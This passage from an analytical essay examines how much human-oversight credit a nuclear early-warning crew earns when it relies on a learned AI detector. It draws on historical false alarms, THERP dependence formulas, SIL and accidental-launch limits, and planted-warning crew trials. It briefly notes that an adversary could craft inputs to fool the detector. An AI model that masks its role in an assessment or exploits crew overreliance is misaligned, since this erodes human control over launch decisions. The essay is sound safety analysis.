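This protection can fail if the error enters after the sensors. The simulation of November 1979 could show a complete attack when no sensor had detected a missile, and the faulty chip changed numbers that NORAD had already processed. The officers caught both errors because they could see sensor data that had bypassed the faulty part of the system. In 1983 the satellites themselves were wrong, so seeing their data directly might not have been enough, and confirmation had to come from the radars.

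A crew therefore needs sensors that work on different physical principles and a way to see their data that bypasses the main computer. The American system in 1980 provided such a bypass only in part. The satellites and one type of radar sent data directly to all four command posts, but the other sensors reported only to NORAD, which passed on its results.

If one learned model fused both streams before the crew saw them, it could remove both kinds of independence. A mistake by the model would look like a report that every sensor supported. If the model made such a mistake once in ten years, the crew would face an apparently confirmed false attack that often, rather than once in 26,000 years, even though the sensors themselves were still independent.

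Fusion software can compare thousands of tracks faster than people can, and it could have flagged the inconsistent numbers of June 1980 at once. But a simple rule could have done that too, and designers can get most of the benefit of fusion without hiding the original data.

Even when the crew can see both pictures, it has to wait for the radars. In the first minutes of an alarm, it may have to say that it does not know yet, and its procedures should allow that answer.

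### Has human judgement worked every time?

On an optimistic reading of this record, people have kept every false report of nuclear attack from leading to a real one, including some that came at very tense moments. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980. They judged that the total system had worked properly because people corrected the machines. Starting the bombers' engines was a sensible precaution that committed nobody to an attack, and a launch would have required many more decisions by senior leaders.

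That argument is strong. Strategic Air Command's first response was meant to be easy to trigger and reverse, so counting it as a failure of judgement would be unfair. The duty officers also handled 147 conferences about possible threats in 18 months, and only four led to a threat assessment.

Other officials were less reassured. GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter after the November alarm that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, told colleagues that such alerts were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him.

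The cases above are too few to settle the disagreement. They include six false reports that crews rejected (two in 1979, three in 1980 and one in 1983). If a crew accepts a fraction *p* of false reports, the chance that it rejects six in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶, which stays above 1% until *p* reaches about 0.54. At 99% confidence, then, the record is compatible with crews that would accept more than half of such reports, though the true fraction is probably much lower.

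Counting all 147 conferences as successful tests would lower the upper limit to about 3%, which is still three times HSE's best figure for a plant operator, one failure in a hundred. Even that count would be far too generous, because many of those events were much easier to dismiss than a full-scale false attack.

The cases are not a random sample. They come mostly from one country over eight months, and they are public because officials leaked, investigated or declassified them. Very little comparable material exists for China, India or Pakistan. Survivorship may also bias the sample, because a failure that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to record it.

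The false alarms could have ended differently in slightly different circumstances. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, points out that one could have coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that the safeguards had weakened in the late 1970s, when military planners adopted an option to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way. Odom objected at the time that warning systems were "just not good enough" for this option (National Security Archive, 2019).

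The age of the equipment limits the evidence further. These crews worked with computers that mostly passed on and displayed sensor data, and they had frequent reminders that the equipment made mistakes. Their success is some evidence of how people perform when they have separate sensors and direct data, and are reasonably suspicious of what the screen shows. Engineers can't apply that evidence to a learned detector unless they keep those conditions.

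### Promises of human control

In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" on nuclear decisions. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress added that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This principle covers what happens after the decision and sets no standard for the warning that leads to it.

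In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, the presidents of the United States and China, both stressed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding and doesn't mention attack assessment. Su and colleagues report that France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States have also endorsed an international document that calls for human control of, and involvement in, nuclear decisions. As of October 2025, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had not taken a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons.

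None of these promises specifies what the human must be able to do. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that begins with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to a national leader. A human is technically still in the loop because the leader makes the decision, but the leader has no other information with which to question the recommendation. Lin adds that it is unclear whether the "loop" in official statements includes assessing early-warning data.

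Su and colleagues find the same gap across the nuclear-armed states, which have not specified which actions must remain under human control. They warn that operators may gradually start to mistake a machine's suggestions for their own independent judgement. A crew could then sincerely report that it had assessed an attack for itself when it had relied on the machine.

US commanders describe AI as an aid. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making, but that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Human authority does not fully solve the problem, however, because the Patriot crews had the authority to hold their fire and still fired.

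In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, is more concerned about AI's indirect influence. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considers its spread through neighbouring intelligence and surveillance systems all but certain. Leaders might then act on a warning without knowing that AI had shaped it, and in a crisis they might not have time to find out. He wants them to know what part AI played in any assessment they receive.

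The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) calls it premature to rely on AI even for recognising patterns in early-warning data, because developers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks and it might learn quirks of the simulations that don't apply to real ones. The association also wants states to keep early warning separate from the systems that authorise a launch, with a person carrying information from one to the other. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater similarly advised keeping the job of judging an attack separate from the job of responding to it.

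Such a separation would stop a false alarm from triggering a launch automatically, but it would do less to stop a person from passing on a convincing one. Lin's conditions for lower-risk uses of AI are more helpful for that. They include enough time for people to review the output, a clear truth to check it against, and the ability to keep working if the AI fails. An attack leaves little time for review, and the crew may not know for certain whether it is real until warheads land or fail to arrive. Designers have much more control over the ability to keep working, and can provide it by making sure the crew can still assess an attack with the detector switched off.

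## How much credit is left when the crew depends on the detector?

The officers who rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could see sensor data that had bypassed the faulty computers. A crew that sees the sky only through a learned detector would deserve less human mitigation credit, and engineers would need a way to work out how much less. They could borrow methods from reactor safety analysts, who calculate how often a whole chain of safeguards fails and correct the result when one failure makes the next more likely.

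### A limit on accidental launch

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose governing AI in nuclear command and control in the same way. They argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop sets no standard of safety, because a state can keep the promise and still run a high risk of accidental launch. They want nuclear-armed states to agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10,000,000 per year, and to keep their systems below it.

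American reactor regulators made a similar change. Their early rules prescribed redundant safety features without considering how likely each accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced probabilistic risk assessment, which maps the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates the probability of each. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had set a benchmark that a reactor accident should release a large amount of radioactivity less than once in a million years of operation. A rule of this kind sets the required result and lets the company choose the method. The NRC gives the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a cord or an automatic device.

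Saltini and Pan think this approach suits AI because states will use AI in different ways, and because new kinds of failure will appear faster than anyone can write rules against them. To test a system against the limit, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with one fault and branches at each safeguard. In Saltini and Pan's example, an AI system invents threat data. Redundant systems may correct the data automatically. If they don't, human operators may check the original readings from the early-warning system. If both safeguards fail, the false data go forward and become the basis for strike recommendations. As a formula:

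accidental launches per year = false reports per year × chance that every safeguard fails × chance that an accepted report leads to a launch

The analysts would do this for every fault that could start such a sequence and add up the results. If the total exceeded the limit, the state would have to give up some high-risk uses of AI or strengthen its safeguards.

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) also describes event trees that begin with an alarm of an incoming missile. It says the results can be very uncertain, but describes questions about a country's own systems as more tractable than the overall risk of nuclear war. How often a detector and its crew make a mistake is one of these more tractable questions.

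The choice of limit is political. Saltini and Pan's example limit is ten times stricter than the reactor benchmark, but a nuclear war could easily be far more than ten times worse than a reactor accident. Suppose an accidental launch led to a war that killed 100 million people. At the limit, someone certain to die in that war would face a risk of 10⁻⁷ per year, a thousand times lower than the upper bound of 10⁻⁴ that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, recommended for nuclear power. But the expected toll would be ten deaths a year, with all 100 million deaths coming in one war. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, use Starr's work to distinguish these two measures, individual and societal risk. They argue that democratic institutions should decide how much of each to accept, and that technical experts should only supply the estimates.

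### Later proposals without a number

Saltini's next paper on the subject, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), has no numerical limit. She would base thresholds on the model's characteristics, its role, and the degree of human control and redundancy. Her principle is that a failure of AI "should never result in catastrophic consequences". Engineers can't show that a probability is zero, so they would still have to decide how low a probability counts as "never", even though the principle sounds stricter than 1 in 10,000,000.

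The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)* (2024) gives states a checklist of open-ended questions for finding and reducing risks. An earlier report by Saltini for the network recommended a moratorium on high-risk models in nuclear command until states agreed on a full risk framework.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a memo by a policy fellow, asks US defence and nuclear agencies to jointly write a standard risk assessment framework covering false outputs, overreliance by operators and resistance to cyberattack. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February roundtable of more than 60 specialists. Its policy options include a special testing regime for nuclear uses of AI, with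 tests of false alarms and of "the full human-AI team in realistic conditions". Neither document sets an acceptable number of errors.

### How dependence raises the chance of error

If the crew's judgement depends on the detector, an event tree that uses the crew's general error rate will understate the chance that the crew accepts a false report. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), written at Sandia Laboratories for the NRC, gives a method for estimating the increase, called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

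Swain and Guttmann start with N, the probability that a person fails at a task when nothing else affects it. They then offer five levels of dependence for how much failure at the preceding task raises that probability. The last two columns show the results when N is 0.01 and 0.1, the best and the usual failure rates that HSE assumes for plant operators.

| Dependence | Failure probability after an earlier failure | N = 0.01 | N = 0.1 |
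|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 0.145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of one formula:

failure probability = a + (1 − a) × N

Here *a* is the degree of dependence: 0 for zero dependence, 5% for low, about 14% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete. At high dependence, an operator who would otherwise fail 1% of the time (N = 0.01) fails about half the time. Making the operator better at the task hardly helps, because cutting N from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the failure probability only from 0.505 to 0.5005.

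Swain and Guttmann developed the formulas for successive human tasks, mainly tasks performed by one person. Applying them to a crew that checks a machine is an extension. The detector's false report replaces the first failure, and N becomes the chance that the crew would reach the same false conclusion if it judged the evidence without the detector.

Some of Swain and Guttmann's examples make the extension reasonable. A firm that prepares tax returns depends completely on its customer's records, so it can't catch a believable false expense. If the customer also fills in a separate return, comparing the two can reveal arithmetic errors in either. Like the firm, a crew that sees only a merged verdict depends completely on what it is given and can't catch a believable error.

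In another example, a technician calibrates three instruments with test equipment that he sets up wrongly once in a hundred times. A wrong setup makes every instrument look as if it needs adjusting. Swain and Guttmann assume that he adjusts the first without question. At the second, he becomes suspicious nine times in ten and finds his mistake, but if he doesn't, he also adjusts the third. He gets all three wrong once in 1,000 (0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1). If the three errors were independent, each with a chance of one in a hundred, he would make all of them only once in a million.

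They also consider how visible the mistake is. The technician misses a wrong setup one time in ten if it calls for only small adjustments, but one time in 1,000 if the adjustments are large. False attack reports probably differ in the same way. The random 2s of June 1980 were easy to notice, like a large adjustment, but a convincing false report from a learned detector would be easier to miss.

Swain and Guttmann say that dependence between two tasks grows as they come closer together in time, place and function, and they advise analysts in doubt to choose the higher level of dependence. A crew that reads the detector's verdict and judges it on the same screen a minute later would score high on all three. Swain and Guttmann also warn analysts to be suspicious of very low estimates of the chance that one person errs and a second fails to catch the error.

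### Where the percentages came from

Swain and Guttmann had no data to support the 5%, 15% and 50% figures. They called these figures "interim values" and chose them to give believable answers. They had rejected an earlier version with steps of 25%, 50% and 75% because even low dependence gave results too far from those for independence. They recommended that analysts use real data whenever they had any.

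More than four decades later, analysts still use the same formulas. Yang and Park tried to replace the percentages with measurements. They used records of students who ran a simulated reactor startup, because professional operators made too few errors on the simple simulator. For eight pairs of actions, they measured how often the second action failed after the first had failed, and compared that rate with an assumed error rate of 0.001. The estimated dependence ranged from about 20% to 100% and was about 50% or more in five of the eight pairs.

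These results suggest that THERP's low and moderate levels may be too optimistic, but the evidence is weak. Each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary. They also found less dependence when the two actions used different areas of the display. This gives some support for showing a warning crew the radar data separately.

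The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since published a different method, in which analysts examine how the first failure changes the situation for the next action. This suits a warning crew better than a fixed percentage, because a false report changes what the crew expects to see and how much time it has left. But it takes more work and leaves more to the analyst's judgement.

### A worked example

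The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that a state adopts a limit of 10⁻⁷ accidental launches per year. An independent second sensor fails to expose a false report once in 1,000 times, and every false report that gets past both the sensor and the crew leads to a launch. The allowed rate of false attack reports is then

limit ÷ (sensor failure × crew failure)

For a crew that accepts one false report in a hundred, this is 10⁻⁷ ÷ (10⁻³ × 10⁻²), or 10⁻² per year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band.

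| Share of false reports the crew accepts | Allowed rate per hour, with second sensor | SIL band | Allowed rate per hour, without it | SIL band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Beyond 4 |
| 0.505 (high dependence) | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | Beyond 4 |
| 1 (no credit) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | Beyond 4 |

Even the most lenient of these rates allows only one false attack report in a hundred years. NORAD's computers produced three serious ones in the seven months to June 1980.

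With the second sensor, the detector stays in the SIL 1 band only if the crew accepts no more than about 1.1% of false reports, and in the SIL 2 band only up to about 11%. A crew with an independent failure rate of 0.01 would exceed the SIL 1 limit at low dependence and the SIL 2 limit at moderate dependence. Moderate, high and complete dependence all lead to SIL 3, so engineers don't have to decide which of the three applies. The West Point cadets, who followed wrong advice in about 8% of the easier rounds, would fit SIL 2, but Skitka's students would exceed its limit even after their lesson on automation bias.

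The second sensor reduces the requirement on the detector by a factor of 1,000, or three levels, while the best crew in the table reduces it by two levels. Without the sensor, the detector needs SIL 4 even with that crew. If the crew instead fails one time in ten, which is HSE's usual figure, the required failure rate is lower than any SIL covers.

But the calculation assumes that the crew always believes the second sensor when it contradicts the detector. In the experiments on automation bias, some people saw contrary evidence and dismissed it. If *s* is the chance that the sensor fails to expose the error, *c* the chance that the crew then accepts the report, and *i* the chance that the crew ignores a sensor that has exposed it, the share of false reports that get through is

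s × c + (1 − s) × i

Suppose *s* and *i* are both 0.001 and *c* is 0.505. The share rises from about 0.0005 to 0.0015, the allowed rate falls to about 7.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the detector needs SIL 4 instead of SIL 3. If the crew ignored the second sensor once in a hundred times, the sensor would lose most of its value. Designers could avoid this by adding simple, separate logic that holds back a report when the second sensor contradicts it, though this logic could also hold back a true report.

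The value of *c* also needs care, because it applies when the second sensor has not contradicted the detector. That sensor may have the same false picture, or the missiles would not yet be in its view. A crew that normally rejects 99% of false reports might reject very few that a second sensor seemed to confirm.

The table also assumes that every false report the crew accepts leads to a launch. This is pessimistic, because senior commanders and the national leader would probably stop some of them. Giving the whole limit to one detector is optimistic, because other faults could also lead to a launch. If leaders stopped nine in ten of the accepted false reports and the detector could use only a tenth of the limit, these effects would cancel out and the table would stay the same.

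### When the detector misses an attack

Saltini and Pan's limit covers accidental launches but not missed attacks, so a detector that never reported anything would meet it. Missed attacks need a separate target, stated as a probability of failure on demand (PFD).

The safeguards also combine differently for false reports and missed attacks. Either the second sensor or the crew can stop a false report, so their failure probabilities multiply. Catching an attack that the detector misses requires both the second sensor to detect the missiles and the crew to believe it while the detector stays silent, so their failure probabilities roughly add.

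Suppose that the state wants its crew to recognise all but one in 1,000 attacks in time. A separate radar misses the attack, or sees it too late, one time in ten. When the radar does report in time, the crew wrongly trusts the silent detector one time in ten. After a missed detection, the backup then fails with a probability of

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19

The detector may therefore miss about one attack in 190 (0.001 ÷ 0.19). High dependence raises the crew's failure rate from 0.1 to 0.55.

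| Backup when the detector is silent | Chance that the backup fails | Allowed PFD of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Separate radar, crew independent of the detector | 0.19 | 5.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Separate radar, crew highly dependent on it | 0.595 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |
| None, because the detector merges all the data | 1 | 10⁻³ |

All three rates fall within the SIL 2 band, so the crew and the radar together never justify a full level of credit. With these figures, even a perfect crew could improve the allowed rate by only a factor of ten, because the radar would still miss one attack in ten. In the last row, the crew has nothing to check and earns no credit.

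The same model produces both kinds of error, so the stricter of the two levels would normally apply to it. In the worked example with a dependent crew, that is SIL 3, because of the false alarms. If the target were one missed attack in 100,000, missed attacks would set the stricter level instead, and it would be SIL 4 with any of these backups.

### Can engineers trust these numbers?

The FAA's standard does not allow probabilities for crew errors, so by that standard the crew figures in the worked example are guesses, and 0.505 is much less precise than it looks.

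Even without an estimate of the crew's reliability, engineers can run the calculation backwards to find how reliable the crew would have to be. If a detector raised one false attack report in ten years and the second sensor worked as above, the crew could accept only one in 1,000 false reports. A reviewer could then ask for evidence that crews do that well, but no published experiment comes close to providing it. Engineers can also assume the worst case, in which the crew accepts every false report. The no-credit row of the worked example does this, so it needs no data on people.

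Saltini and Pan acknowledge that probabilistic risk assessment handles human, organisational and cultural factors poorly, so they want states to keep layers of redundant safeguards as well as a numerical limit. They also accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that the lowest achievable risk is still too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate.

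That is a good reason to do the analysis, but a weaker reason to let it set the detector's level. If any of the probabilities is wrong by a factor of 100, the result moves by two SILs. The record of false alarms can't narrow the range much, because it is consistent with crews accepting anywhere from almost none to half of such reports.

The detector's own error rate may be even harder to establish. With the second sensor, engineers would need about 460, 4,600, 23,000 and 46,000 years without a false attack report to show with 99% confidence that the detector met the allowed rates in the four rows of the worked example.

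Developers could shorten this by running the detector on archived data. Twenty years of records from ten satellites would provide 200 satellite-years in a few days of computing. That is less than half of what the most lenient row requires, and it counts only if the satellites saw different conditions and nobody had used the records to train or adjust the detector. The archive might not include the combination of sun and clouds that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983. Simulations can add rare conditions, but only those that somebody thinks of. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable noted that AI models can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so good average performance on ordinary nights is weak evidence of how the detector will perform on an unusual one.

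It is therefore better to base the safety case on the second sensor and the simple logic that compares its output with the detector's. Engineers can test those parts separately, and their failures don't depend on what the detector learned. This works only if the detector's model doesn't also use the second sensor's data.

Failure rates do not account for deliberate deception. An adversary who wanted to cause a false alarm would look for an input that fooled the detector, and might try to fool the second sensor at the same time. Both errors would then have the same cause, so multiplying their probabilities would be meaningless. Analysts can instead assume that the deception succeeds and ask which safeguards would remain.

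### Four ways to assign the level

Engineers could deal with the crew in four ways when they assign the detector's level. The rules need different amounts of evidence.

| Rule | How engineers set the level | Evidence needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | Assume that the crew believes every false report and every silence | The worst outcome, and proof that any technical safeguards are independent | Gives no reward for a better-informed crew |
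| One level for a proven check | Lower the level by one if the crew has an independent check | Separate data, enough time, and trials of how often crews accept false reports | Invites disputes over what is independent |
| Numerical limit | Calculate the allowed error rate from an agreed limit | Failure rates for the detector, sensors and crew, including dependence | Depends on figures that nobody may be able to measure |
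| One function | Rate the crew and detector together | Trials of the whole team with false and real attacks | Trials can't demonstrate very low rates |

Giving no credit is the easiest rule to apply and the hardest to abuse. It can still allow a lower level for technical reasons, such as the second sensor in the worked example. However, a programme that gets no credit for giving its crew a separate radar picture may decide not to pay for one. The rule could also require a level that no learned detector can reach, and the state would then have to do without the detector or openly accept the risk.

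In the industrial scheme, neighbouring SILs differ by a factor of ten, so one level of credit corresponds to a crew that accepts at most one false report in ten. In the worked example, such a crew moves the detector from SIL 3 to SIL 2. Aviation's severity classes are mostly a factor of 100 apart, so one level of credit there would require a crew that accepts at most one false report in a hundred. The levels of the US military index have no numerical spacing, so the credit there depends more on judgement.

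A cap of one level also prevents a programme from claiming extra credit for the commanders and the leader when they rely on the same verdict as the crew. Engineers would have to assess false alarms and missed attacks separately. In the example above, even a crew with its own radar did not earn a level of credit for missed attacks.

Of these rules, only a numerical limit shows how much a better sensor, crew or detector would help. It also requires somebody to state how much risk the country accepts. But its precision can mislead, and the organisation that supplies the estimates has an interest in the result. Khlaaf and Myers West raise a similar concern when they accuse AI companies of taking over decisions about acceptable risk.

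Rating the crew and detector as one function avoids having to separate their errors. Engineers would assign a criticality level to the job of judging whether an attack is under way, and test the crew and detector together at that job. Industrial plants already do something similar when they rate a safety alarm together with the operator who responds to it. The crew's dependence on the detector would need no separate correction because the tests would include its effects.

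The detector's developers would still need a level for their software. Without proof that the crew is independent, the cautious choice is the level of the whole function, which means giving no credit. A better average in the trial can also mask new errors, as the overall scores of Skitka's students did. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety standard for AI because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A fair trial would therefore report false alarms and missed attacks separately, as well as whether the team did better than people alone.

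### Crew trials with planted false warnings

Every rule except the first needs evidence of what crews do when the detector is wrong, and the most direct way to get it is to plant false warnings in simulator trials.

A trial could also measure dependence directly. One group of crews would judge false attack scenes from the sensor pictures alone, and a second group would judge the same scenes with the detector's false report added. Suppose that the first group accepts 5 of 100 scenes and the second accepts 43. Solving the general THERP formula for *a* gives

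a = (0.43 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.4

A dependence of 40% would be close to THERP's high level. With low dependence, the second group would have accepted only about 10 scenes. A trial of this size can distinguish the two, so it could refute a programme's claim that its crew is nearly independent, but it would be far too small to show that a crew accepts fewer than one false report in a hundred.

The planted warnings should include mistakes the detector made in testing, because what misled the detector may also mislead the crew. Some should arrive when a second sensor has not yet detected anything. The memo from the Federation of American Scientists recommends testing operators in conditions close to real use, for example when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. The false warnings also need to be rare, because crews that expect one in every session will be more suspicious than they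 would be after a year of quiet shifts.

Trials take longer when warnings are rare. If 20 crews each received one false warning a month, the programme would collect 240 results a year. It would take a little over two months to collect the 44 consecutive rejections that support a claim that crews accept fewer than one false warning in ten, and nearly two years to collect the 460 or so that support a claim of fewer than one in a hundred.

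The results apply only to the detector and displays that the crews used. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report recommends barriers against "function creep", so that a tool introduced for support can't take on riskier work without new tests and approval. A detector that at first flagged hot spots from one satellite would need a new trial if it later merged data from every sensor. It might also need one after being retrained. A programme that retrained its detector every year could repeat the trial for the one-in-ten claim each time, but it would never finish the longer trial needed to claim one in a hundred.
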